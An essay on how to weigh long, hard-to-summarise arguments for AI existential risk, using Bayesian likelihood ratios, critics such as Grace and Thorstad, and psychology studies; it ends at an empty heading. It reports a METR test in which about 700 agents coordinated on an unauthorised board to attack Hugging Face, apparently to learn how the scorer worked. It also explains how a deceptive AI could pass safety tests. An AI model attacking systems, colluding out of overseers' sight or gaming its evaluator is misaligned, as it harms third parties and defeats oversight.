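# How much weight to give arguments for AI danger that cannot be summarised quickly or persuasively

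## The question and the ideas it needs

Some people who study artificial intelligence think that it could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Their arguments are long and draw on machine learning, economics and philosophy. They often say that a newcomer needs hours, sometimes weeks, before the conclusion stops sounding like science fiction. Many capable people have heard the arguments and remain unconvinced. Some of them take this as a sign that something is wrong with the arguments, because they think a good argument would be shorter or would have persuaded them by now. The question of how much weight such arguments deserve is as much about evidence and persuasion as about AI, and a person can make progress on it without first settling whether the danger is real.

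A typical exchange took place on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate. In the comments on his post *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner told a defender of the case for AI doom that he would ignore any argument that did not fit into two sentences together with its evidence. Another reader replied that nobody learns even a slightly complex topic that way. By then the dispute had shifted from AI to what a listener may fairly ask of an argument.

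### The basic case and an objection to each step

The case does have a compact form. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, a 2026 essay, is one attempt at it, though its author admits that it came out longer than a "simplest case" perhaps ought to be. Stripped of its reasons, the basic case for AI danger runs:

1. People will build AI that is more capable than they are.
2. That AI will pursue goals, as well as answer questions.
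3. People may fail to make those goals the right ones.
4. The result could be a catastrophe.

That is already twice what Zoellner allows, and it gives no reason to believe any of it. Each step also faces at least one serious objection.

The reasons to expect AI more capable than people are the money going into it and the trend in its abilities. The heads of the largest AI companies have said that they mean to build it, and *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* judged in February 2026 that AI systems matched, or nearly matched, skilled professionals at coding and competition mathematics. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts questions how far ahead of people such systems could get, which she calls the problem of headroom. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and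 crosses, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. People also improve as their tools do, so AI should be compared with a person equipped with AI. Grace guesses that there is plenty of headroom. The objection is therefore more a reason to expect a smaller likely lead for AI than to expect none, but the argument for catastrophe depends a good deal on the size of that lead.

Grace argues that the case needs AI systems to have a particularly strong kind of goal, that of a utility maximiser. Such a system always takes the action that does most for its goal, and so has a use for nearly every resource within reach. Many useful systems could fall well short of that. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a vast list of reflexes (if the body is in the hallway, move north) and never looks for new ways to get houses tidy. She calls such things "weak pseudo-agents"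 and thinks that buyers may prefer them, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company by unforeseen methods. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* replies that incentives favour stronger agents, because an AI that runs a whole factory is worth more than one that advises its owner.

Events since 2022 have at least partly supported that reply. Companies now sell agents that carry out whole projects. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, described a July test in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board. But METR thought the attack served mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, which is a much narrower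 aim than controlling everything.

People worry that AI systems will have the wrong goals because engineers train a model and hope it learns the goals they intend, rather than writing those goals in directly. The objection is that goals close to the intended ones may be good enough. Grace points out that people's values already differ, and that a future run on a neighbour's values would not obviously be a disaster. Machine learning also copies many things closely, and programs that generate faces rarely omit the nose. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related point about crude instructions. In a well-known illustration by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everybody tumours so that it has enough people to experiment on. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put that plan to the language model GPT-4o,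 which rejected it and gave the right moral reasons.

This is evidence that the model understands what people object to, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, because a deceptive system would understand the same thing. Grace concedes that if training can produce a system that pretends to share its trainers' goals until it can act freely, then how closely it seems to copy those goals is no longer reassuring.

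The argument from wrong goals to catastrophe relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, at humanity's expense if necessary. Thorstad objects that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A defender of the argument has to show that AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

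Other philosophers think the step is weakened but not refuted. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) concludes that the argument "should at least be taken seriously", partly because its authors doubt that a moderate amount of power would serve an AI nearly as well as a massive amount. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that critics such as Thorstad find a lack of support for the claim. A lack of support doesn't show that the claim is false, so the step remains open.

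The critics still do not put the probability of danger at zero. Grace thinks the danger is a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that there is none. A sceptic here is someone who has heard some version of the case and gives the danger a low probability, which may still be several per cent.

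### What "too long" can mean

The complaint that the case for AI danger is too long or too complicated conflates four properties of an argument. The first is length, measured in words or in hours of hearing (the time and attention a listener gives it). The second is the number of load-bearing premises, those that would defeat the argument if they were false, as opposed to explanation and illustration. The third is how persuasive the argument is, and the fourth is how easily an outsider can check it. A commenter under *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* said that an argument's truth, persuasiveness and ease of understanding have little to do with one another. That may overstate it, but an argument can have any one of the four properties and lack the rest.

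A family historian might write three hundred pages to show that her great-grandfather was a duke's son. Her argument is merely long, since all of it depends on one claim, that a letter said what an aunt remembered. Her cousins don't believe the claim, and nobody can look at the letter because it has been burnt.

A short argument can depend on several premises. A football supporter might say that his team will win the cup because the striker will be fit, the manager will forgive him, the rain will hold off and the other side will field its reserves. If the team needs all four things to happen, his one-sentence argument depends on four premises. It convinces only him, and he can't check it before the day of the match.

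"There's no smoke without fire" is even shorter and relies on one premise. It has persuaded many people to believe rumours about private conversations that they could not check.

The last example is from arithmetic. In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly better than even, because 23 people make 253 pairs and each pair has about one chance in 365 of matching. Many people who hear this refuse to believe it, though anyone with a stack of school registers can test it in an afternoon.

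The basic case for AI danger rates differently on each of these measures. It can be stated in the four lines above or fill a shelf of books. It has about four premises, though the number depends on how an author divides the argument. Thorstad works from a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that has six, including that people will have strong incentives to build such systems and that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Listeners disagree about whether the case is persuasive. Anyone can check today whether companies are building agents that pursue goals, but nobody can observe the final step in advance without taking the risk the argument describes.

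If someone managed to summarise the argument in two sentences, the summary might be more persuasive, but it would rely on the same essential premises as the long version, and those premises would be no easier to check.

### Three questions, and some arithmetic

Suppose someone hears faint scratching behind the kitchen cupboards. She can ask whether there is a mouse, whether faint scratching justifies believing there is one, and whether to put the rice in a jar tonight. The answers can differ, since there may be a mouse even if she has poor grounds for thinking so, and using the jar may be sensible even if there probably isn't one.

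The argument about AI raises the same three questions: whether the conclusion is true, whether a particular listener is justified in believing it given what they have heard, and what anybody should do in the meantime. A person who has heard a two-minute pitch may be right to withhold belief from something true. People can also agree about the probability and disagree about what to do. Zoellner puts the chance of doom at 2 to 20 per cent and calls that very low, but several commenters under *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* replied that a probability in that range is already a reason for urgent action.

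The mouse example also introduces the small amount of probability theory that the rest of the argument needs. The householder starts with a credence of 20 per cent that there is a mouse, where a credence is the probability she gives to a claim. That is odds of 1 to 4, or one chance that there is a mouse for every four that there isn't. She leaves a dab of peanut butter on the floor overnight. She thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of being gone by morning if there is a mouse, and a 10 per cent chance if there isn't, because the dog might eat it.

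How much should an empty floor tell her? The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For the missing bait that is 60 divided by 10, or 6. To get her new odds she multiplies the old odds by the ratio:

(1 : 4) × 6 = 6 : 4, which is a credence of 60 per cent.

Untouched bait has a 40 per cent chance if there is a mouse and a 90 per cent chance if there isn't. The ratio is 4/9, and so:

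(1 : 4) × 4/9 = 1 : 9, which is a credence of 10 per cent.

The two results have to fit together. Before she goes to bed, the overall chance that she will find the bait gone is 20 per cent (0.2 × 0.6 for the mouse, plus 0.8 × 0.1 for the dog). If she averages the two credences she might hold in the morning, giving each its chance of coming about, she gets 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 20 per cent, exactly where she started. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the observation:

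P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings shaped much of the debate about AI danger, named this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that title. If one outcome of a test would raise a credence, the opposite outcome must lower it, and the rise and fall must balance when each is weighted by its probability. For the householder, a small chance of a 40-point rise balances a large chance of a 10-point fall.

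Yudkowsky takes his example of people breaking the rule from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The judges treated both a wicked life and a good one as proof of guilt, since witches take care to seem virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison against the accused. Judges who reason like that learn nothing about guilt from how the accused lived or behaved, however sure they feel.

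Advocates and sceptics must both accept that if a clever listener's conversion would count in favour of the case for AI danger, the same listener's refusal must count against it. The rule also applies to critics' replies. In *The failure of counter-arguments argument* (2013), Stuart Armstrong took the weakness of those replies as a reason to believe the case more. How far a refusal should move anyone depends on how likely it was if the case is sound. If the householder had known that mice in her street are wary and leave strange food alone on 85 nights in 100, the untouched peanut butter would have lowered her estimate of the chance of mice from 20 per cent to about 19.

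## When a sceptic's refusal is evidence against the danger

Armstrong wrote *The failure of counter-arguments argument* for people who find an argument convincing but are not sure that they should. The argument might come from Karl Marx, an eloquent creationist, or Yudkowsky on AI. Readers can check Marx against history and the creationist against science, but neither history nor science could settle much about AI in 2013, and even a clever reader can miss a false premise or a gap in the logic. Armstrong advised looking at how the argument had fared against opposing experts, who know the subject and have a motive to find the flaw. If their criticisms are incisive, or defenders have to keep patching the argument, it is probably flawed. If the criticisms keep failing, it is more likely to be sound. Armstrong called this good Bayesian evidence, not proof, meaning that it should move a credence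 as the missing peanut butter did.

Armstrong thought that critics of the case for AI danger had repeatedly failed. His example was Holden Karnofsky's critique of the value of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the danger. Armstrong and Yudkowsky both replied, and Armstrong admitted that they had mostly restated old points with a new emphasis. After a few such replies, he thought, writing the next one became mechanical. He attributed 30 per cent of the strength of the case to the argument itself and 70 per cent to the failure of the counter-arguments. He would have given the failures a larger share if the most prominent people in AI had taken "a really good swing at it" and failed.

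But somebody has to decide that a criticism has failed. When a commenter asked whether the criticisms were objectively unconvincing or had merely failed to convince him, Armstrong chose the latter and called it a judgement call. Another commenter pointed out that people who strongly believe something tend to find objections to it weak. A believer should therefore be wary of that judgement. Defenders may have stock replies because critics keep making the same mistake, or because they would give those replies to any criticism. Critics also need a clear statement of the argument, but one commenter noted that in 2013 a reader had to get through half of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays, to understand just one of the main arguments properly.

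Critics have since had better versions of the case to respond to, and Grace and Thorstad have gone through it step by step. Their objections don't refute it, but by Armstrong's own test, anyone who finds them serious should give up some of the confidence he drew from critics' earlier failures.

### The failure-to-convince argument

A commenter on Armstrong's post replied that if experts' failure to refute an argument is evidence for it, then its failure to convince them is evidence against it. The commenter called this the "Failure to Convince" argument. Armstrong agreed, since he would have believed the case for AI risk more if all the experts had been convinced. He described their refusal as "a (small) worry". He thought it small because he saw many reasons to doubt that the experts were being rational about AI risk, and because he could name only one, the economist Robin Hanson, who had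 seriously engaged with the arguments and still rejected them.

Other commenters attached two conditions: the experts must have considered the argument properly, and a good argument must have had a good chance of convincing them. A dismissal based on the first thought that comes to mind is very weak evidence. A sound argument is unlikely to convert an expert creationist, so his refusal is almost no evidence about biology. One reader complained that the demand for proper consideration resembled a familiar LessWrong excuse, that scientists who reject the forum's favourite ideas are "only smart in the lab". The complaint is fair when the argument's defender has no sign of carelessness except the expert's disagreement, but it is weaker when there is other evidence, such as the expert rebutting a claim that nobody made.

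With the conditions included, the argument runs:

1. Capable people heard the case for AI danger and considered it properly.
2. They remained unconvinced.
3. Such people are more likely to remain unconvinced if the danger is not real than if it is.
4. So their refusal lowers the probability that the danger is real.

Most of the dispute is about the third line. It is a claim about a likelihood ratio:

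R = P(unconvinced | danger real) / P(unconvinced | danger not real)

If R is 1, the refusal is not evidence either way. If R is below 1, the refusal is evidence against the danger, and the lower R is, the stronger that evidence. If R is above 1, the refusal is evidence for the danger. R could be above 1 only if capable people were harder to convince of a real danger than of an imaginary one, and a defender who believes this has to accept that their agreement would be evidence against the danger.

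### Two hearings with invented numbers

Suppose an onlooker gives the danger a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that a capable friend has heard the case and rejected it. How far her credence should fall depends on how the friend heard the case. The persuasion rates below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Hearing | Convinces if the danger is real | Convinces if it is not | Onlooker's credence after a refusal | After a success |
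|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pitch | 10% | 7% | 9.7% | 13.7% |
| Long hearing | 50% | 15% | 6.1% | 27% |

The short pitch leaves 90 per cent of listeners unconvinced if the danger is real and 93 per cent if it isn't. The refusal therefore has a ratio of 0.90/0.93, or about 0.97:

(1 : 9) × 0.97 = 0.97 : 9, which is a credence of 9.7 per cent.

For the long hearing the ratio is 0.50/0.85, or about 0.59:

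(1 : 9) × 0.59 = 0.59 : 9, which is a credence of 6.1 per cent.

If the long hearing succeeds, the ratio is 0.50/0.15, or about 3.3, and the onlooker's credence rises to 27 per cent. The rise is much bigger than the fall because she should expect the long hearing to convince her friend only 18.5 per cent of the time.

Refusing the short pitch is weak evidence against the danger because the pitch fails with nearly everyone, whether or not the danger is real. Two minutes cannot cover much inferential distance (the number of unfamiliar ideas a listener must accept before the last step makes sense). The denominator of R, the chance of a refusal when the danger is not real, cannot exceed 1, so R cannot be smaller than the chance of a refusal when the danger is real. If the pitch leaves nine listeners in ten unmoved even when it is right, R is at least 0.9. One refusal can then lower the onlooker's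 probability of danger from 10 per cent to no less than 9.1 per cent, and the probability falls that far only if the pitch never convinces anyone when the danger is not real.

A sceptic who says a good argument would have convinced him by now is therefore partly claiming that he would probably have accepted the conclusion if it were true. He might be right. One way to check is to ask when an argument last led him to accept something comparably strange, and how long it took. If he can name a few such occasions, his refusal should lower a believer's confidence more than Armstrong's "small" suggests.

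The friend, however, should not count his own refusal twice. The onlooker uses his reaction as a substitute because she has not heard the argument or cannot judge it, but he has already weighed each step. If that brought him to 5 per cent, he can't then treat being unconvinced as a reason to lower the figure further.

### Ten sceptics and one objection

Ten refusals are sometimes ten times as much evidence as one. Suppose that ten people sit through the long hearing and refuse independently, meaning that once we know whether the danger is real, one person's answer doesn't help predict another's. The onlooker multiplies her odds by 0.59 ten times, and her credence drops from 10 per cent to about one chance in 1,800. Ten independent refusals of the short pitch would lower it only to 7.4 per cent, a smaller fall than one refusal after the long hearing produces.

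Real sceptics often share a reason. Suppose all ten heard at the same lecture that no machine could get far ahead of human ability, and each refuses on that ground. If the lecture was certain to affect everyone the same way, the last nine refusals add no evidence and the credence stays at 6.1 per cent. The effect would seldom be that uniform. Suppose instead that, once one of them has refused, each of the others refuses with probability 95 per cent if the danger is real and 97 per cent if it isn't. All ten refusals together then lower the credence to 5.1 per cent, and the onlooker would learn more by examining the shared objection than by finding an eleventh person who holds it.

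People tend to overlook whether sources are independent. In experiments, they were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports of it came from one original source as when the sources were independent, even when they had just agreed that independent sources were more believable.

Armstrong's readers debated the same problem from the other side. In the comments on *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, one suggested that if a hundred experts all make the same flawed objection, the failures after the first few add very little evidence. Another replied that the repetition is informative because it shows that the experts can't find a better objection. The first commenter had anticipated this, suggesting that people with the same training may all think of the same flawed objection and then stop looking, so a better one may exist that none of them has tried to find. That seems the better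 account of how busy people treat an argument from outside their field. It also limits how much support a sceptic can claim from many experts who all gave the same quick answer.

How someone selects a group of sceptics can further weaken the evidence. Suppose a thousand people have had the long hearing. At the invented rates above, about 500 of them reject the case if the danger is real, and about 850 if it is not. A magazine editor who wants ten articulate sceptics for a feature can easily find them either way, so readers learn nothing from the feature about whether the danger is real, however capable the ten are. Readers would need to know what proportion of the thousand rejected the case, which the editor has no reason to print.

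Choosing people who disagreed before they heard the argument has a milder effect. They are harder to convince whether or not the danger is real, which moves the ratio towards 1. This applies to a 2023 study that brought sceptics and concerned experts together, because its organisers wanted people who disagreed. Selection also affects the evidence from people who are persuaded. People who find the short pitch silly rarely volunteer for the long hearing, so those who finish a course on AI danger and come out worried were probably half persuaded when they enrolled. Selection can distort Armstrong's test too, because it assumes that any effective criticism would appear where readers could find it. Armstrong thought this assumption reasonable when a commenter asked about it, but the commenter pointed out that whoever controls a discussion can admit only the bad criticisms.

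### How a poor argument can lower belief

A listener may not only reject an argument but also come away believing its conclusion less than she did before. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, called this the weak evidence effect in 2011. In one of their questions, described by Brown University (2011), people estimated the chance that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some of them first read that a bill offering a $250 tax credit for such cars had passed the Senate. They gave lower estimates than people who had read nothing about the bill, although a separate group, who saw only the sentence about the credit, rated it as evidence in favour.

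The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Scharfenberg (2011), in *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, reported an experiment with 98 people, run about a month before the 2010 American mid-term elections. Some participants read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race there, and others did not. Participants could take $10 for certain, or gamble on receiving $30 if the Republicans won back the House of Representatives. Those who had read about the endorsement were less willing to gamble on the Republicans.

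Fernbach and his colleagues explain this as a mistake in which people focus on the one cause they are given and forget the others. People who read about the tax credit ask how many cars $250 will sell, when they might otherwise have thought of petrol prices or better batteries. If they are right, a pitch for AI danger can do harm by being specific. A newcomer who has heard only that an AI might order a deadly virus from a laboratory may judge by the odds of that one story, and give the danger a lower probability than if she had simply been asked about it. Her estimate would then be lower for no good reason, so she should consider the other ways things could go wrong before settling on a number.

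Another explanation makes the fall reasonable. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 students at Cardiff University a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics at Newcastle. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, read a reference, and rated him again. In the first group's reference, the teacher who had taught James maths throughout his last two years at school wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. Their ratings fell. A second group read the same remark from a tutor who met James once a term, and their ratings did not reliably change. A third group read the maths teacher's praise for James's grasp of proofs and theories, followed by the remark about punctuality, and their ratings rose.

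Punctuality is not a fault, so the students must have been reacting to what the maths teacher had left out, and several of them gave that as their reason. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't find Oxford on a railway timetable concludes that the train won't stop there, because she trusts the list to be complete. Reasoning from missing evidence is good when the evidence would probably have turned up if it existed, though textbooks have long treated it as a fallacy, "the argument from ignorance". *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) traces that tradition back to John Locke.

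The likelihood ratio here again compares how probable the teacher's silence is if James is good at maths with how probable it is if he isn't. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the maths teacher would fail to mention a gift for maths 10 per cent of the time, and would say nothing about maths 80 per cent of the time if James didn't have one. The ratio is 1/8, and a reader who began at 50 per cent drops to 11 per cent. The tutor might keep silent 90 per cent of the time if James is gifted and 95 per cent if he isn't, so the same reader would drop only to 49 per cent. Harris and colleagues asked their students for probabilities of this kind. Of the 62 who had read only the weak remark, four gave answers that did not predict a fall, and none of those four lowered their rating. Four people are too few to show much, but the predicted and actual ratings also correlated moderately well (0.43)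 across the whole group. A fuller article, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013), describes the process as an inference from "critical missing evidence".

Fernbach's team wrote in their abstract that their second experiment ruled out one explanation for their results, that people took weak evidence to mean that nothing stronger existed. The LessWrong post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces the abstract, and commenters there were not persuaded. One argued that people usually offer their best evidence for a claim, so poor evidence suggests that there is nothing better.

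Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found a way to separate listeners who reason like this from those who don't. In their game, two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other earns it if the judge decides they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick they expected each contestant to show, and then played the judge.

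Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick. By itself, it slightly favours his side. But if it is his longest, the other four are no longer than that, and the average of all five is probably nearer four inches. About two-thirds of the participants had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. A weak stick backfired with this group, whose average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third had expected contestants to hold something back, and their average was 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how hard they were thinking. Even so, there would be no reason to expect this difference if people merely neglected other causes.

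Both explanations could well be right, each in its own setting. Someone who mentions a tax credit in a questionnaire isn't obviously campaigning for electric cars, whereas a referee or a contestant plainly wants something. A person arguing that AI could kill everyone is much more like the referee, but the experiments still differ a good deal from her situation. Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that all five of his studies required quick, intuitive decisions, and none of the work with James or the sticks involved an argument that takes hours to follow.

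### When "this is the best they have" is a fair inference

The experiments suggest that a listener should count a poor argument as evidence against its conclusion only if she has some reason to think that the speaker knows the strongest evidence, wants to persuade her, and has had room to present it. James's maths teacher met all three conditions, but the tutor did not meet the first. An acquaintance who repeats something about AI from a podcast is in the tutor's position. If his account is muddled, the listener has learnt something about him, but her credence in the danger should stay about where it was.

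A leading advocate with an hour to spare, or someone writing a book, is closer to the maths teacher. In a LessWrong thread about a popular book on AI danger, one sceptic argued that a book ought to collect the best arguments for its position, so he would count an unconvincing book as evidence against the position, and as better evidence than a bad impression formed after little reading. A defender answered that this book was deliberately short and meant for beginners. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving out the detail of an argument, but a weaker one for leaving out its best evidence, since even a beginner's book has room for the strongest example its authors know.

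Advocates may also hold back deliberately. Barnett and colleagues note that a speaker who fears looking biased can have a motive to avoid her strongest arguments. Someone briefing a minister about AI might leave out extinction and talk about fraud and cyberattacks, because she expects him to stop listening if she mentions it. If the minister concludes that these are the worst dangers anybody fears, his inference is reasonable, but she has misled him. Her omission gives him no information about the risk of extinction.

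Long presentations also often mix good arguments with bad ones. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, ran four experiments on political and health topics. Adding moderately strong arguments to a strong one made it more persuasive, while adding weak ones undermined it. This seems to conflict with the result for James, whose ratings rose when a remark about punctuality followed real praise. The difference may depend on whether people judge the arguments one at a time or all together. A listener's refusal after a long presentation could therefore reflect the worst thing he heard, so an onlooker should ask him which step he rejected. His refusal deserves full weight if he names a premise the argument depends on, but much less if he objects to a far-fetched illustration.

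### A claim about moons before the telescope

The defender in that thread offered a harder test. Suppose, he wrote, that before telescopes existed somebody tells you that the planets are other worlds like ours and that several of them have moons, and supports this with a convoluted philosophical argument that may be invalid. You are rightly unconvinced, but he argued that you should not then list "lack of proof" as a reason against the claim. If you gave the claim a 1 per cent chance before hearing the argument and give it about 1 per cent now, you doubt it because your prior (the credence you started with) was low, not because the argument failed.

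An opponent replied that anyone who believed in the moons on such grounds would have been merely lucky. He was right, but the defender had not claimed that the listener ought to believe in them. The defender later replaced the moons with an unnamed "wild idea", because the truth of the example was distracting people.

Given the date, the likelihood ratio supports the defender. Before telescopes, nobody could have had good evidence about the moons of other planets, so a believer would have had to rely on convoluted philosophy whether or not the moons existed. The chance of hearing a bad argument is therefore about the same in both cases, so the likelihood ratio R is close to 1 and the credence stays at 1 per cent.

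Suppose the same conversation takes place when every observatory has a telescope, and the speaker owns one but still offers only the convoluted argument. If the moons existed, he would almost certainly have told you to come and look. If the chance that he would argue so badly is 5 per cent if they exist and 90 per cent if they don't, the likelihood ratio is 1/18, and your credence falls from 1 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. The same argument now counts heavily against its conclusion, because better evidence should have been available by then.

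One defender of the case for AI danger accepted that weak evidence is a reason for doubt when the hypothesis predicts that strong evidence should be easy to find. For example, if an argument for doom implied that every AI system of today's size would be obviously sociopathic, the absence of such systems would count against it. Only part of the basic case can be tested this way now. Its last step, in which AI systems far more capable than people defeat them, cannot be observed yet, so the lack of direct evidence for it is little reason to believe or doubt it. Its earlier steps concern systems that people can already examine. If defenders could produce no sign that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, that would be a reason to doubt the case.

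He also mentioned that MIRI expects agreement about the danger to be hard to reach before such AI exists. If MIRI is right about that, capable people will often remain unconvinced even if the danger is real, so each refusal is only weak evidence against it. A refusal isn't evidence for the danger either, since people who think there is no danger also expect capable people to reject the argument. And MIRI's expectation is a reason to discount refusals only if there are grounds for it other than the refusals themselves. A defender who adopts it because listeners rejected the argument, and who would have counted their agreement as confirmation, is reasoning like the judges in the witch trials Spee described.

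## Why a sound argument may take long to explain

There may be independent reasons to expect even a correct case for AI danger to convince people slowly. The case certainly takes a long time to examine. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, writes that he set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the danger, but needed several months of reading, thinking and talking. An argument might take that long because its ideas are new to the listener, or because it is muddled, in which case more time would not make it clear.

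### Ideas the listener does not have yet

Yudkowsky argued in a 2007 essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, that explanations often fail because of inferential distance, the number of steps of reasoning between what a listener already knows and the conclusion. He imagined our ancestors in bands of at most 200 people, with no writing. Someone who found an oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they might want water. Since explanations rarely needed more than about one step, a person who made a claim with no obvious support was probably a liar or an idiot. Yudkowsky thinks people still listen and explain as if this were so, and that explainers go back one step when they need to go back two or more.

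He offers no experiment to support the story about our ancestors, but anyone who has tried to explain the offside rule to someone who has never watched football will recognise the difficulty. His own example is a biologist who defends evolution as "the simplest explanation". This convinces a physicist, who has learnt from the history of science how much that phrase can justify. Someone without that background finds the remark mildly interesting and thinks the biologist's confidence in it looks like arrogance.

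The same thing happens with the claim that an AI which passes its safety tests may still be dangerous, because a deceptive one would pass them too. People in the field understand this immediately. A newcomer who thinks of a program as a list of instructions may ask why the programmers don't find the deceptive line and delete it. The explainer then has to say that nobody wrote such a line. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and they cannot reliably read its goals from those numbers. The score depends only on the answers, so an honest system and a deceptive one can get the same score. The newcomer needs all of this before she can start to argue about the claim.

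Inferential distance is a good explanation of why a sound argument might take long to explain, but people can also use it to excuse an unsound one. An astrologer can tell a doubter that she would understand if she had studied the charts for as long as he has. Yudkowsky warns that a speaker who hints at special background knowledge will sound condescending. A listener who has heard the same excuse for unsound arguments also has good reason to be suspicious.

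### Premises that insiders leave out

People who share premises can argue briefly because they don't have to state them. When Zoellner asked for two-sentence arguments, one defender replied that an argument's length depends largely on what the speaker and listener already accept. He then gave a short argument for anyone who already expects superintelligent AI within a few decades. He wrote that nobody knows how to give current kinds of AI any particular set of values, and most of the people building them don't treat this as a real problem, so the AI's values won't be friendly to humans. An opponent answered that this skipped 99 per cent of the argument, and that it assumed "human values" are a single coherent thing and that AI systems will act on values at all.

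The defender was right about length, but his opponent also pointed out that leaving a premise unsaid does not make it more likely to be true. Insiders who have agreed on something for years may stop noticing that they assume it. An outsider who makes them spell it out slows the conversation down but may also find a real gap. Grace, for example, doubted whether useful AI systems need strong goals, and someone who had always taken such goals for granted would never have reached that doubt.

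### Every listener has a different objection

Yudkowsky begins *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, by admitting that he had tried and failed several times to organise such a list well. Readers come with different ideas about why people would survive. Each wants him to start with the point that seems obvious to them, and some get angry when he starts with another.

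In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, tried to collect the cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the danger. *The Crux List* contains well over a hundred questions. It asks whether intelligence stops being much use beyond the human level, whether a large company already counts as a superintelligence, and how long people would be willing to switch off the internet to stop an AI that had escaped. The questions did not reduce to a few central ones, and Mowshowitz thinks this reflects the problem itself, which has "no compact central disagreement".

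People disagree about what they are trying to predict. Mowshowitz mentions a Twitter thread in which people disagreed strongly about whether most of 20 imagined futures would count as catastrophes. Zoellner and one of his critics meant different things by "doom". Zoellner meant a universe populated by AI of no moral worth. His critic distinguished human extinction, which he gave a 20 to 40 per cent chance, from a future in which people survive but lose most of what they might have had, which he thought much more likely.

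Answering objections that a listener doesn't hold can waste a lot of time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are ten common objections, that each listener holds two of them, and that each takes three minutes to answer. A nine-minute talk can answer three objections, which covers three of the 45 possible pairs, so it answers both of a given listener's objections only one time in 15. A talk that answers all ten takes 30 minutes, and 24 of those are spent on objections she doesn't hold. A friend who began by asking what she doubted would need six minutes to answer her.

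Written cases for AI danger therefore look longer than the case any one reader needs. Nielsen struggled to write a conventional essay and eventually wrote an imaginary interview instead, distilled from conversations with many people. A sceptic who has read a long book and found most of it irrelevant may still not have come across the six-minute argument that addresses his own doubts.

*Re The Crux List*, a reply on LessWrong, took the length of Mowshowitz's list as a sign that the probability of doom depends on many details nobody can know in advance. That is a reason to distrust very high estimates as well as very low ones. The length is a weaker reason to think the argument itself is hopelessly complicated, because many of the questions matter only in certain futures. For example, how long the internet could stay off matters only if an AI has escaped and people have decided to stop it.

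### Disagreement that no step contains

Two people can agree about every step of an argument and still disagree about its conclusion if they started with different credences. Suppose one person begins with a credence of 1 per cent that the danger is real, and the other with 30 per cent. They both listen to the case for an hour and judge that what they heard is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

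(1 : 99) × 4 = 4 : 99, which is a credence of about 4 per cent.

(3 : 7) × 4 = 12 : 7, which is a credence of about 63 per cent.

A sceptic and a defender of the basic case will not reach agreement by spending another hour on its steps, because they disagree about the priors they brought to it. The sceptic may compare AI to earlier technologies that frightened people but turned out to be manageable, while the defender may see it as the first thing people have made that could outwit them. Both comparisons have some merit, but neither is a step in the basic case, so a summary of the case leaves out the source of their disagreement.

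Zoellner said, roughly, that he started from a very low prior and counted the weaker arguments together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. A commenter asked him to imagine arguing with somebody whose prior was 50 per cent. Zoellner would then have to explain where his own prior came from, and his explanation would probably seem as vague and irrelevant to that person as the doom arguments seemed to him. People form priors from years of reading and experience, much of which they couldn't list, so sceptics as well as defenders need a long time to explain theirs.

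### What a short version loses

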